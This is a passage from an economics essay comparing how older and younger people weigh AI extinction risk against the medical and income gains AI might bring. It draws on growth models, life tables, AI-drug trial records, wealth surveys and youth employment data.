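| 10% income growth | 5.3% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Infinite income | 8% | 11% | 9% | 13% |
| Infinite income and half the death rate | 37% | 50% | 16% | 38% |

Income alone causes little disagreement between old and young. At 10% growth, the 20-year-old would accept slightly more extinction risk than the 80-year-old, because income takes time to build up and the 80-year-old would see less of it. If income became infinite at once, the 80-year-old would accept more risk. Without AI, 60 years of ordinary 2% growth would still more than triple the 20-year-old's income, so AI has less to add for them.

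Differences in wealth can matter more than this difference in age. The acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite income is 16% for someone with 60 years left who consumes half the national average, compared with 11% for a person of average means with 15 years left. Jones argues more generally that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on higher living standards.

Medicine creates a larger gap between old and young. If each person's death rate is constant over time, halving it doubles remaining life expectancy for both. Most of the difference between 37% and 50% therefore comes from discounting, because a young person's extra years start decades from now and an old person's start soon. Without discounting, the two figures would be 53% and 55%.

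Real death rates change this result. Halving them at every age would add about seven and a half years for a 20-year-old and four for an 80-year-old. Neither gain doubles remaining life, because the risk of death climbs steeply in old age. The gain is a much smaller share of the 20-year-old's remaining life, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 16% for the 20-year-old and 38% for the 80-year-old. On these figures, a launch with a 25% risk would be worth taking for the 80-year-old but not for the 20-year-old.

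As with the break-even risk, the gap between older and younger people is wider if success adds a fixed number of years. With infinite income, 20 extra years for everyone and a constant hazard, someone with 60 years left would accept a risk of up to 23%, and someone with 15 years left would accept up to 55%.

### What one person's calculation leaves out

Applying a planner's formula to one person leaves out people not yet born. Jones's planner would accept a 91% risk of extinction in one case, partly because a lower death rate, with births unchanged, makes the population grow faster forever, but one person doesn't benefit from that growth. With γ = 2 and any discount rate of zero or more, nobody of any age in the constant-hazard model would accept a risk above 57% in exchange for infinite income and a halved death rate.

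The calculation also leaves out children. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a selfish person with someone who values the well-being of a whole family line. The selfish person discounts the future because they might die or humanity might become extinct. They treat the two risks alike because either event would end their own consumption.

Someone who cares about the family line as much as themselves has less reason to discount the future because they will die, since their descendants can enjoy what they miss. If births balance deaths in the family, only the risk of extinction remains in the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary case in which a child counts for less because it carries only half of a parent's genes. The parent's death then still matters, but less than it does to a selfish person.

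Caring about descendants as much as oneself could completely remove the disagreement over income. If a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old both cared this much about a family of constant size and discounted at 1%, each would accept a risk of about 5% for infinite income, because their own life expectancies would no longer affect the answer. Probably few people care that much about distant descendants, so most would fall between this result and the selfish one.

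Growiec and Prettner's main finding is that believing extinction is more likely makes people more impatient, which weakens their reason to invest in preventing it. The exception is when people believe a particular measure would lower the risk.

Extinction risk from causes other than AI would increase the impatience of the young more than that of the old. A 1% yearly risk would cut a young person's expected remaining life from 60 years to 37.5, but an older person's only from 15 to 13. Young people who think humanity will probably not last would therefore have less reason to wait for safer AI, and their interests would move closer to those of the old.

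Like Bostrom's launch-or-never test, Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, a limitation Jones also acknowledges. If the chance of extinction is worse, as many people feel, the acceptable risks would be lower for both old and young.

Jones also leaves out the option of a pause, comparing only launching AI now with never launching it. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds a pause, along with ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is not running. In one example, AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, which a six-month pause lowers to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves total well-being only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%.

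A high chance of dying soon works like a high discount rate, so the same pause would be worth less to an old person than to a young one, as in Bostrom's delay formula. Houlden's results also show that a planner who would accept a risk today might still do better to wait, so a risk can be acceptable in these models even when launching at once is not the best choice.

### Paying to make AI safer

Jones later asked how much society should spend on reducing the danger if it is going to build AI anyway. His calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year of US GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death.

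In the main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations and finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

Changing one assumption at a time gave results from 5.9% to 23.2% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Giving some weight to one future generation, equal in size to the present population, raised the main result from 15.8% to 29.5%.

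These figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about 1.6 years of GDP. He values a person's remaining life after the danger passes at roughly 120 years of consumption, so cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. The March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

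When all ten years of costs are included, the 1% risk Jones uses would justify no spending in the main example. A 5% risk would justify about 8% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk about 16%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Large spending would therefore be justified if those estimates are right. In the abstract of his published chapter (2025), Jones still concludes that most scenarios justify at least 1% of GDP a year.

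People with few years left to live have much less reason to pay to reduce extinction risk. In Jones's model, the risk arrives after ten years, by which time more than half of today's 80-year-olds will have died of other causes. If each year of life has the same value, the draft's formula implies that anyone with less than about 17 years left should want to spend nothing on reducing the risk.

With the full cost included and a 5% risk, that threshold rises to about 24 years, the remaining life expectancy of an American aged about 60. A 20-year-old would want everyone to contribute about 14% of their income each year. These results depend on how much people of different ages value reductions in risk, which may not match their remaining years of life.

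This disagreement is about who should pay, not necessarily about how fast AI should develop. An 80-year-old could welcome safety research funded by younger taxpayers, as long as it did not delay medical progress. But the economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, doubts that money alone would be enough. He writes in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI development dramatically. If he is right, making AI safer would mean that older people wait longer for treatments, which could be worse for them than a tax.

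Gans also thinks a slowdown is unlikely because AI is so economically valuable. He argues that people would have little reason to threaten a superintelligence that was useful to them, so it would have little reason to kill them in self-defence. That argument addresses only one route to catastrophe, and Gans sees more danger from people who use less advanced AI to cause harm.

The economist Judith Chevalier accepts Jones's central conclusion but questions whether societies value protection from extinction as highly as he assumes. In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), she compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill people in every country. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. This implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for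 the same period.

Chevalier suggests that people may find tiny risks hard to judge, or may not think of extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Countries can also leave others to pay for protection that benefits everyone. She expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that restrains its AI industry gives up income while its rivals keep developing theirs.

Low spending on protection against asteroids does not show that people would refuse to pay to avoid a much larger risk from AI. But in Jones's main example, if people valued protection at only a tenth of his figure, even a 20-year-old facing a 5% risk would want to spend nothing once all ten years of costs were counted.

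## Forecasts and trial evidence on how soon AI medicine could extend lives

Bostrom's 1,400-year lives and Jones's halved death rates are assumptions about medicine. The idea that older people gain most from faster AI progress also assumes that new treatments would arrive in time and would help people who are already old.

### The case for rapid progress

The best-known optimistic forecast is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before running the AI company Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that can direct laboratory work. He thinks it could cut cancer deaths by 95% or more and double the human lifespan to about 150.

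The 5 to 10 years start only once such AI exists, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. On that schedule, the treatments would arrive between about 2031 and 2036. An 80-year-old today has a 74% chance of living another five years and a 44% chance of living another ten.

Amodei's main reason is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of these discoveries also could have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. He concludes that millions of expert AI researchers working in parallel could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

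He expects clinical trials to cause less delay than they do now. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months because the vaccines worked so well.

Amodei repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2025. He reasoned that if ordinary research would double the human lifespan in 100 years, and AI can do a century's work in 5 to 10, then doubling it that soon is "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. His conclusion holds only if another century of ordinary research would double lifespans.

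He says his predictions are guesses made without a rigorous method, and his company sells AI. Ray Dogum, who follows drug development closely as chief editor of a trade publication, writes in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that he is "highly doubtful" AI will cure most diseases in the next ten years.

### Evidence that life expectancy is nearing a limit

Amodei points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, so another doubling would be "on trend". But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood and middle age, and rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent. In Arias and colleagues' US life table for 2024, 84% of people reach 65. If nobody died before that age, life expectancy at birth would rise only from 79.0 years to 84.7.

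*Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), by the demographer Jay Olshansky and his colleagues, found that life expectancy in the world's longest-lived populations has risen more slowly since 1990, and that each further gain now requires a larger fall in death rates. Average life expectancy increased between 1990 and 2019 but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024).

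Olshansky's team thinks that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing, according to the German medical magazine sportärztezeitung. Even that would be a large increase for Americans, since at 2024 death rates 3% of women and 1.2% of men would reach 100.

Critics reply that past trends can't show what a new kind of medicine would do. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that earlier treatments brought only small gains because they dealt with the symptoms of ageing, whereas companies are now trying to treat its causes. It concedes that none of these new therapies is in wide use.

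Olshansky largely agrees that research on the biology of ageing could break through the limit on life expectancy, which he calls "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" in Flood's *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*. His data are therefore good evidence against large gains from ordinary medicine, but weak evidence about what AI could achieve if it found a way to slow ageing.

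### Curing one disease or slowing ageing

Curing a single disease adds little to life expectancy because the people it saves still face every other cause of death. If medicine eliminated one in five deaths at every age, which is about cancer's share of all American deaths, life expectancy at birth would rise by about 2.6 years at 2024 death rates. A 20-year-old would gain 2.5 years and an 80-year-old 1.2. Cancer tends to kill at younger ages than this assumes, so the gain from curing it would be somewhat larger.

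Slowing ageing would extend lives far more, but mainly for the young. If a treatment halved the speed of ageing, a person who had taken it for ten years would have the death rate of someone only five years older than they were when they started. If it were available today, a 20-year-old would gain about 44 years of life expectancy. An 80-year-old, whose death rate is already high, would gain about 3.

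Older people would gain much more from a treatment that repaired the damage of ageing. Amodei expects researchers to find ways to prevent Alzheimer's disease but warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. If he is right, today's 50-year-olds could benefit from a discovery that comes too late for many 80-year-olds, even those who live to see it.

### Where AI-found drugs stand in late 2026

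No regulator has yet approved a drug that AI discovered, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, a public tally last checked on 25 November 2026. It counts 117 drug candidates developed with AI that had entered human trials by July 2025.

One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, which the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It mainly affects older adults, who typically live two to four years after diagnosis. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before an application for approval.

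In the earlier Phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo. After 12 weeks, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, according to Insilico Medicine's announcement of the Phase 3 programme (2026). The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

The new trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see initial results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030 if all goes well (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). A typical patient diagnosed today has at best about an even chance of living until then.

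Insilico identified the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that the discovery work, from identifying the target to refining the drug molecule, took about 18 months with AI, compared with the usual four to five years. But Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that once a drug candidate is ready, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Approval in 2030 would come almost 11 years after the company found the target. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives 10 to 15 years as the normal range and puts the median time in clinical trials at 8.3 years.

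Another drug, the psoriasis treatment zasocitinib, may win approval sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on it in early 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. But people disagree about whether AI discovered it, because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Approval would also be poor evidence that AI can extend life, since psoriasis is mainly a skin disease.

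### Success rates in trials

AI-discovered drugs have done better than usual in early trials but about average in later ones. Jayatunga and colleagues examined the record up to the end of 2023, and *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* summarises their results. In Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, compared with an industry rate of about 40–65%. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work in patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with an industry rate of about 40%.

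With only ten drugs in Phase 2, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But IQVIA (2026), a health data company, also found in more recent data that drugs developed with AI succeed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs, and that too few have finished Phase 3 to judge their success rate there.

The high Phase 1 success rate may also overstate how much AI helps. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most of these drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

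If AI raised Phase 1 success from 50% to 87% and changed nothing else, the share of drugs entering trials that eventually win approval would rise from about 8% to 14%. That would be a meaningful improvement, but far short of a tenfold acceleration. The economics publication ProMarket reports that a Boston Consulting Group analysis also found a positive but modest overall effect on success.

Some AI drug programmes have also clearly failed. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach would not work well. Such failures remain common in drug development despite the use of AI.

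These records come from recent AI systems, so they don't rule out Amodei's forecast about much more capable ones. But someone who is 80 now also needs the trials to finish within their lifetime. If researchers identified a new drug's target today and the drug took as long as rentosertib, it would reach patients in late 2037, when nearly four in ten of today's 80-year-olds will still be alive.

Trials of drugs against ageing could be especially slow, because ageing takes decades. Amodei thinks researchers most need reliable biological measures of ageing, so that they can tell whether a treatment works without waiting for people to die. Until those measures exist, such drugs will be easiest to test on old people. In a group of 1,000 untreated 80-year-olds, about 46 will die within a year, compared with fewer than one in a group of 1,000 people aged 20. A one-year trial of that size could therefore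 show a clear effect from a drug that quickly halved the death rate only in the older group.

Zhavoronkov also hopes to treat ageing. He calls lung fibrosis a "gateway" to other uses of rentosertib. He says TNIK looks like a longevity target, but that proving this will take many more experiments.

### Who would live to receive an earlier treatment

Suppose an effective treatment will arrive in 15 years, but faster AI could bring it in 10. The table uses 2024 US death rates to show how many people in every 1,000 would still be alive on each date. The last two columns give the average gain in life expectancy from having the treatment five years sooner. One column is for a treatment that adds 20 years to the life of anyone who receives it, and the other is for one that halves the speed of ageing from then on.

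| Age now | Alive in 15 years | Alive in 10 years | Extra people who receive it | Average gain if it adds 20 years | Average gain if it halves the speed of ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 984 | 991 | 7 | 0.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 50 | 897 | 945 | 48 | 1.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 70 | 561 | 756 | 195 | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80 | 171 | 437 | 266 | 5.3 years | 0.3 years |
| 90 | about 8 | 82 | about 74 | 1.5 years | under 0.1 years |

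The number of extra people who receive the treatment peaks at 274 per 1,000 at age 78, then falls quickly. By 90 it is lower than at 60, because most 90-year-olds would die before either date. The figures for 90-year-olds are partly estimates, since the life table stops at age 100.

The age at which people would gain most from faster AI depends on when the treatment would arrive. If faster AI brought it forward from ten years away to five, 85-year-olds would gain most. If the treatment came in 15 years instead of 20, 72-year-olds would. Both groups would be in their late eighties or about 90 when the earlier treatment arrived. Older people's interests therefore differ, and a healthy 75-year-old may have a much larger stake in a treatment ten years away than a 92-year-old does.

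Which generation gains more years also depends on what the treatment does. If it adds the same number of years at any age, speed matters most to people in their late seventies and hardly at all to the young, who will almost all live to receive it anyway. But if it only slows ageing, older people don't gain the most from speed. With a five-year delay, a 20-year-old loses more than four years of life expectancy, because they spend those five years ageing at the full rate, while an 80-year-old loses only a few months.

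These calculations assume that everyone can get the treatment as soon as it arrives. Amodei notes that medicines usually reach wide use once companies have developed them, but Bostrom expects new treatments to take further time after trials to reach enough people to affect global death rates. Delays in supply would favour the young, who are more likely to live through them. The calculations also use averages, which don't reflect differences in health between people of the same age.

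### Specialised medical AI or faster frontier AI

Older people need faster development of frontier AI, the most capable general systems, only if narrower tools can't deliver the same medicine in time. Two existing specialised tools don't depend on building superintelligence. Insilico designed the drug rentosertib with AI trained to generate molecules, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which won its creators a Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins.

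Even the time that specialised AI already saves in drug discovery could matter a great deal. If it cut three years from discovery, so that a treatment arrived in 12 years instead of 15, an 80-year-old's chance of living to receive it would rise from 17% to 32%. This gain applies only to drugs that have not yet reached human trials. For drugs already in trials, more trial sites and faster enrolment would probably help more than a better AI model.

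The argument for frontier AI is that specialised tools may solve the wrong problem. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. AI's record is strong in Phase 1 but ordinary in Phase 2, which suggests that it can already design good molecules but can't yet identify which targets matter. Amodei argues that solving this requires a "virtual biologist" that can plan experiments, invent methods and direct a whole research programme. Such a system would probably need many of the general abilities that make frontier AI risky.

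But a more capable system could face the same shortage of evidence. Amodei himself says that extra intelligence may not help much when data are missing, and that experiments on living things can take a fixed amount of time. If those are the main obstacles, better medical data and more laboratories might deliver much of what people hope to get from frontier AI.

Nobody knows how much of the benefit would come from specialised AI and how much from frontier AI. Suppose ordinary research would produce a treatment in 15 years, specialised AI would shorten that to 11, and frontier AI to 10. An 80-year-old's chance of receiving the treatment would rise by 21 percentage points with specialised AI and by only another 6 with frontier AI. If specialised AI saved no time, the whole 27-point gain would depend on frontier AI.

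Suppose that going faster adds a risk of immediate death for everyone. If the treatment adds 20 years to any life, the highest extra risk worth accepting for those full five years is about 29% for the 80-year-old and 0.2% for the 20-year-old. If it only halves the speed of ageing, the figures are about 3% and 5%. Their interests conflict sharply only with the first treatment, and only if frontier AI brings it sooner.

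Bostrom warns that specialised AI could spread the ability to make new and more lethal biological weapons, which would threaten people of every age. But he also notes that if it produced an effective treatment for ageing, people would have less reason to hurry superintelligence. An 80-year-old could therefore reasonably want governments to speed up medical AI while slowing down frontier AI.

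## Data on jobs and wealth: which ages gain from AI and which lose

Even without new medicines, a retired shareholder could want faster AI if it raised profits at the expense of wages. If AI instead raised wages by making workers more productive, young people would have the most to gain, because they depend mainly on future wages.

### What people own at each age

The main official figures for the United States are in the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), the latest report on a survey it repeats every three years. Liu (2026), in *Average Net Worth by Age in America (2026 Data)*, lists the survey's median net worth, meaning what the middle household owns minus what it owes, for each age group:

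| Age of head of household | Median net worth, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Under 35 | $33,000 |
| 35–44 | $156,000 |
| 45–54 | $255,000 |
| 55–64 | $411,000 |
| 65–74 | $432,000 |
| 75 and over | $505,000 |

After inflation, the median net worth of U.S. families aged 75 and older rose by 37% in three years, while that of the youngest group fell by 23%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026). The oldest families are now the wealthiest. In *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, Rugaber (2026) attributes this to steady stock market gains.

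Total wealth is even more concentrated among older people. Households headed by someone aged 55 or over held 74% of household wealth in late 2025, and those headed by someone under 40 held less than 7%, according to Federal Reserve estimates collected by the website Wealth in America. In mid-2025, households headed by someone aged 70 or over held $19.7 trillion in company shares and mutual funds, almost twice as much as those headed by someone under 55, according to the charting site Voronoi. Axios reported in *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) that shares made up a record 33% of all household wealth by the end of 2025, after a rally driven by AI.

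Some figures are more favorable to young people. Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators*, found that wealth per household has grown especially fast since 2019 among people under 40, mostly because of financial assets, though this did little to reduce the inequality between groups. A blog post, *Average Wealth for Younger Generations Continues To Exceed Past Generations* (2026), finds that today's young adults are richer on average than earlier generations. But a few rich people can pull up an average, whereas the 23% fall is for the median household. Both findings also rely on quarterly estimates that are fully checked against the survey only once every three years.

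A rough calculation shows how much more wages matter to young people than wealth does. If a 25-year-old will earn $50,000 a year for 40 years, those wages are worth about $1.16 million today at a 3% discount rate, or 35 times the median net worth of households under 35. If AI cut those wages by 3%, the loss would be larger than the gain from doubling a typical young household's net worth.

An 80-year-old with the median wealth of $505,000 has no wages to lose. If a third of that wealth is in shares, a doubling of share prices would add about $170,000. A 10% rise in wages would not directly benefit the 80-year-old, but it would be worth $116,000 to the 25-year-old.

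Many old people would gain much less than this. The richest households own most shares, so the typical older family probably has less than a third of its wealth in them and more in its home. An elderly tenant who lives on Social Security owns almost no capital, and the government funds those benefits mainly with a tax on wages. Wealthy older people may leave their gains to their children, which would help some young people and widen the gap between them and their peers.

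### Models in which smarter machines make the young poorer

Economists study conflicts like this with overlapping-generations models, in which young workers and older people share an economy and each generation replaces the one before. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) uses a simple version in which people live for two periods. The young do unskilled work and invest part of their wages in machines and in their own training. In old age, they live on the income from both.

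In this model, machines can replace unskilled workers but still need skilled people to run them. When the machines improve, young people's wages fall, while the older generation earns more from both its machines and its skills. The young then save less, so the next generation starts work in an economy with fewer machines and fewer skills, which lowers its wages further.

In the worked example, machines suddenly become ten times as productive, and young people's wages fall at once from 5.10 units to 2.53. The model's equations give a total long-run fall of 68%. Later generations earn a much higher return on their savings, but this only brings their spending in old age back to its original level. Each of these generations is as badly off as if its spending had fallen by 44% in both halves of life. Only people who are already old when the machines improve are better off.

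Those winners were young while wages were still high and old when returns jumped. A young person in this model would therefore want the better machines to arrive, but only after they have finished living on a young worker's wage. The next generation would want the same delay for itself, so this is an age effect, like the one that death rates produce.

Better machines do not always lower young people's wages in the model. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between two inputs when their relative cost changes. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers and the elasticity is 2, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by 2%. Wages for unskilled work fall when:

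ε_ML > ε_SN / θ

- ε_ML is the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled labour.
- ε_SN is the elasticity between skilled labour and whatever machines and unskilled workers produce together.
- θ is skilled labour's share of total income.

For example, if skilled labour receives half of all income and ε_SN is 1, better machines lower the wages of the young only if ε_ML is above 2. In the worked example, machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers, so ε_ML is infinite and the wages of the young are certain to fall.

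As evidence that this may already be happening, Sachs and Kotlikoff cite the incomes of American men. The median income of men aged 45 to 54 was 4% higher than that of men aged 25 to 34 in 1950 and 41% higher in 2011. The trend is much weaker for women, and Sachs and Kotlikoff accept that competition from low-wage countries explains part of the change in wages. The figures also end long before today's AI.

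In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues model an economy in which firms produce goods from capital and computer code. Under some conditions in the model, people who lose good jobs can no longer afford what the machines make, and everyone is worse off in the long run.

In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that in some versions of their model, a small improvement in robots makes later generations poorer, while a large one makes them richer. Harm to the young is more likely when people save little and when customers readily switch to goods that robots can make. If that is right, young people could be worse off with moderately capable AI than with AI that raises output enormously.

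All three papers conclude that governments could use taxes and transfers to share the gains. In the two-period model, taxing part of the older generation's windfall and giving it to the young would leave every generation better off. The old and the young would then have less reason to disagree about the pace of AI, though they would have more reason to argue about the tax. However, Benzell and colleagues found that a blunt measure, such as requiring technology to be open source, could make matters worse.

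### A model in which AI raises wages

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy of workers and retirees with three inputs to production: labour, AI capital, and physical capital such as buildings and ordinary equipment. More AI replaces workers in some tasks but also raises output, which increases the demand for labour. In the main version of the model, the second effect is larger. Wages and the returns to savings both rise, so workers and retirees both have reason to welcome better AI.

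Wages rise in this model as long as the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is below 1/α, where α is physical capital's share in production. With α at 0.33, the threshold is about 3.03, and Yango sets the elasticity at 2.

When the amount of AI doubles, the effect on wages depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour. Wages rise by about 7% if the elasticity is 2, fall by 9% if it is 10, and fall by 13% if AI is a perfect substitute for people. These figures assume that AI and human labour at first contribute equally to the work they share, and that the number of workers and the stock of physical capital stay the same.

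Yango considers values above the threshold implausible because studies of labour and capital in general have found elasticities between about 0.4 and 1.3. Those studies mostly cover machines that each did a narrow range of jobs, whereas superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly everything. Direct estimates for AI are scarce. Past elasticities are therefore reasonable evidence about the next few years but weak evidence about a world with superintelligence.

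The models also differ in their results because of how they treat saving. In Yango's equations, if investors built enough new physical capital to bring its return back to the original level, wages would be no lower than before, however easily AI replaced people. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's two-period model, the economy can't recover this way because all savings come from young people's wages, which have fallen. Real economies have other savers, including companies and rich older people, so this model probably exaggerates the long-run damage.

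### Employment of young workers since 2022

The best-known evidence on who is losing work comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compare employment across the groups at each age.

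From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. In July 2025, the gap was 15%. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% even in exposed jobs.

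Firms reduced their employment of young people mostly by hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing them. Base pay hardly changed, so a young person who is hired earns about as much as before. The declines are largest in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI, while young people's employment has held up in occupations where people mostly work alongside it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by 4%. Among people aged 22 to 25, growth in other jobs offset most of the decline in the most exposed ones, leaving total employment 2% lower.

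The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated on 21 October 2026, shows young workers' employment losses deepening in occupations exposed to AI, with faint signs of the same trend among workers up to age 34. AI can do little of a home health aide's work, and young aides are gaining jobs faster than older ones. But over the past year employment of young women fell by 3.6% even in the least exposed occupations, compared with 5.4% in the most exposed, which suggests that AI is only part of the cause.

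### Other explanations for the gap

ChatGPT appeared eight months after American interest rates began to rise, and just as technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may also have made firms less willing to train beginners, and school closures may have left recent graduates less well prepared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in other ways. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth.

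| What the comparison allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 19% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18% | 17% |
| Remote work | 15% | 19% |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9% | 6% |
| All three | 8% | 5% |

On this evidence, interest rates explain little of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from earlier rate changes that mainly affected goods producers. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations makes little difference.

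Education matters much more. After adjusting for all three factors, the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. But education could be either a rival cause or the route by which AI has its effect. The smaller figures are better if the pandemic damaged new graduates' skills, but if AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

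Pandemic hiring explains some of the decline. Among young workers, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022. The other 17 points came later and need another explanation.

The largest doubt is whether the result holds for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13% in the ADP sample but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2% could easily be zero. Results from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, which may be partly because the Census Bureau recently changed how it weights its survey. The ADP sample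 also overrepresents large firms and leaves out new ones, which may be hiring some of the young people that older firms no longer hire.

Other researchers have found smaller effects or none, as in Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Johnston and Makridis, using American data up to 2024, found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. Frank and colleagues (2026) found that exposed jobs were already declining before ChatGPT. Most of these results cover either workers of all ages or earlier years, so they don't rule out losses among the youngest workers.

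Together, the studies make it likely that fewer young people are getting office jobs that AI can partly do, but they don't show how much of this AI has caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. Even the full 19% would be a loss for only some young people, since 43% of employed 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample worked in less exposed occupations when ChatGPT appeared, so a young nurse and a young programmer may want AI to develop at quite different speeds.

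### When older workers lose instead

The economists Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull argued in *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996) that resistance to new technology may come from experienced workers. In their model, people learn skills that work with only one technology and vote on whether to allow a better one. Those who have mastered the old technology would lose the value of their skills, so they may vote to block the new one. Young people who have not yet trained can learn the new technology from the start and gain from its higher productivity for longer.

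Whether retraining pays off depends heavily on how many working years a person has left. If retraining means two years without income and workers retire at 65, a 25-year-old needs a wage about 5% higher afterwards to break even, ignoring discounting, while a 60-year-old needs one 67% higher.

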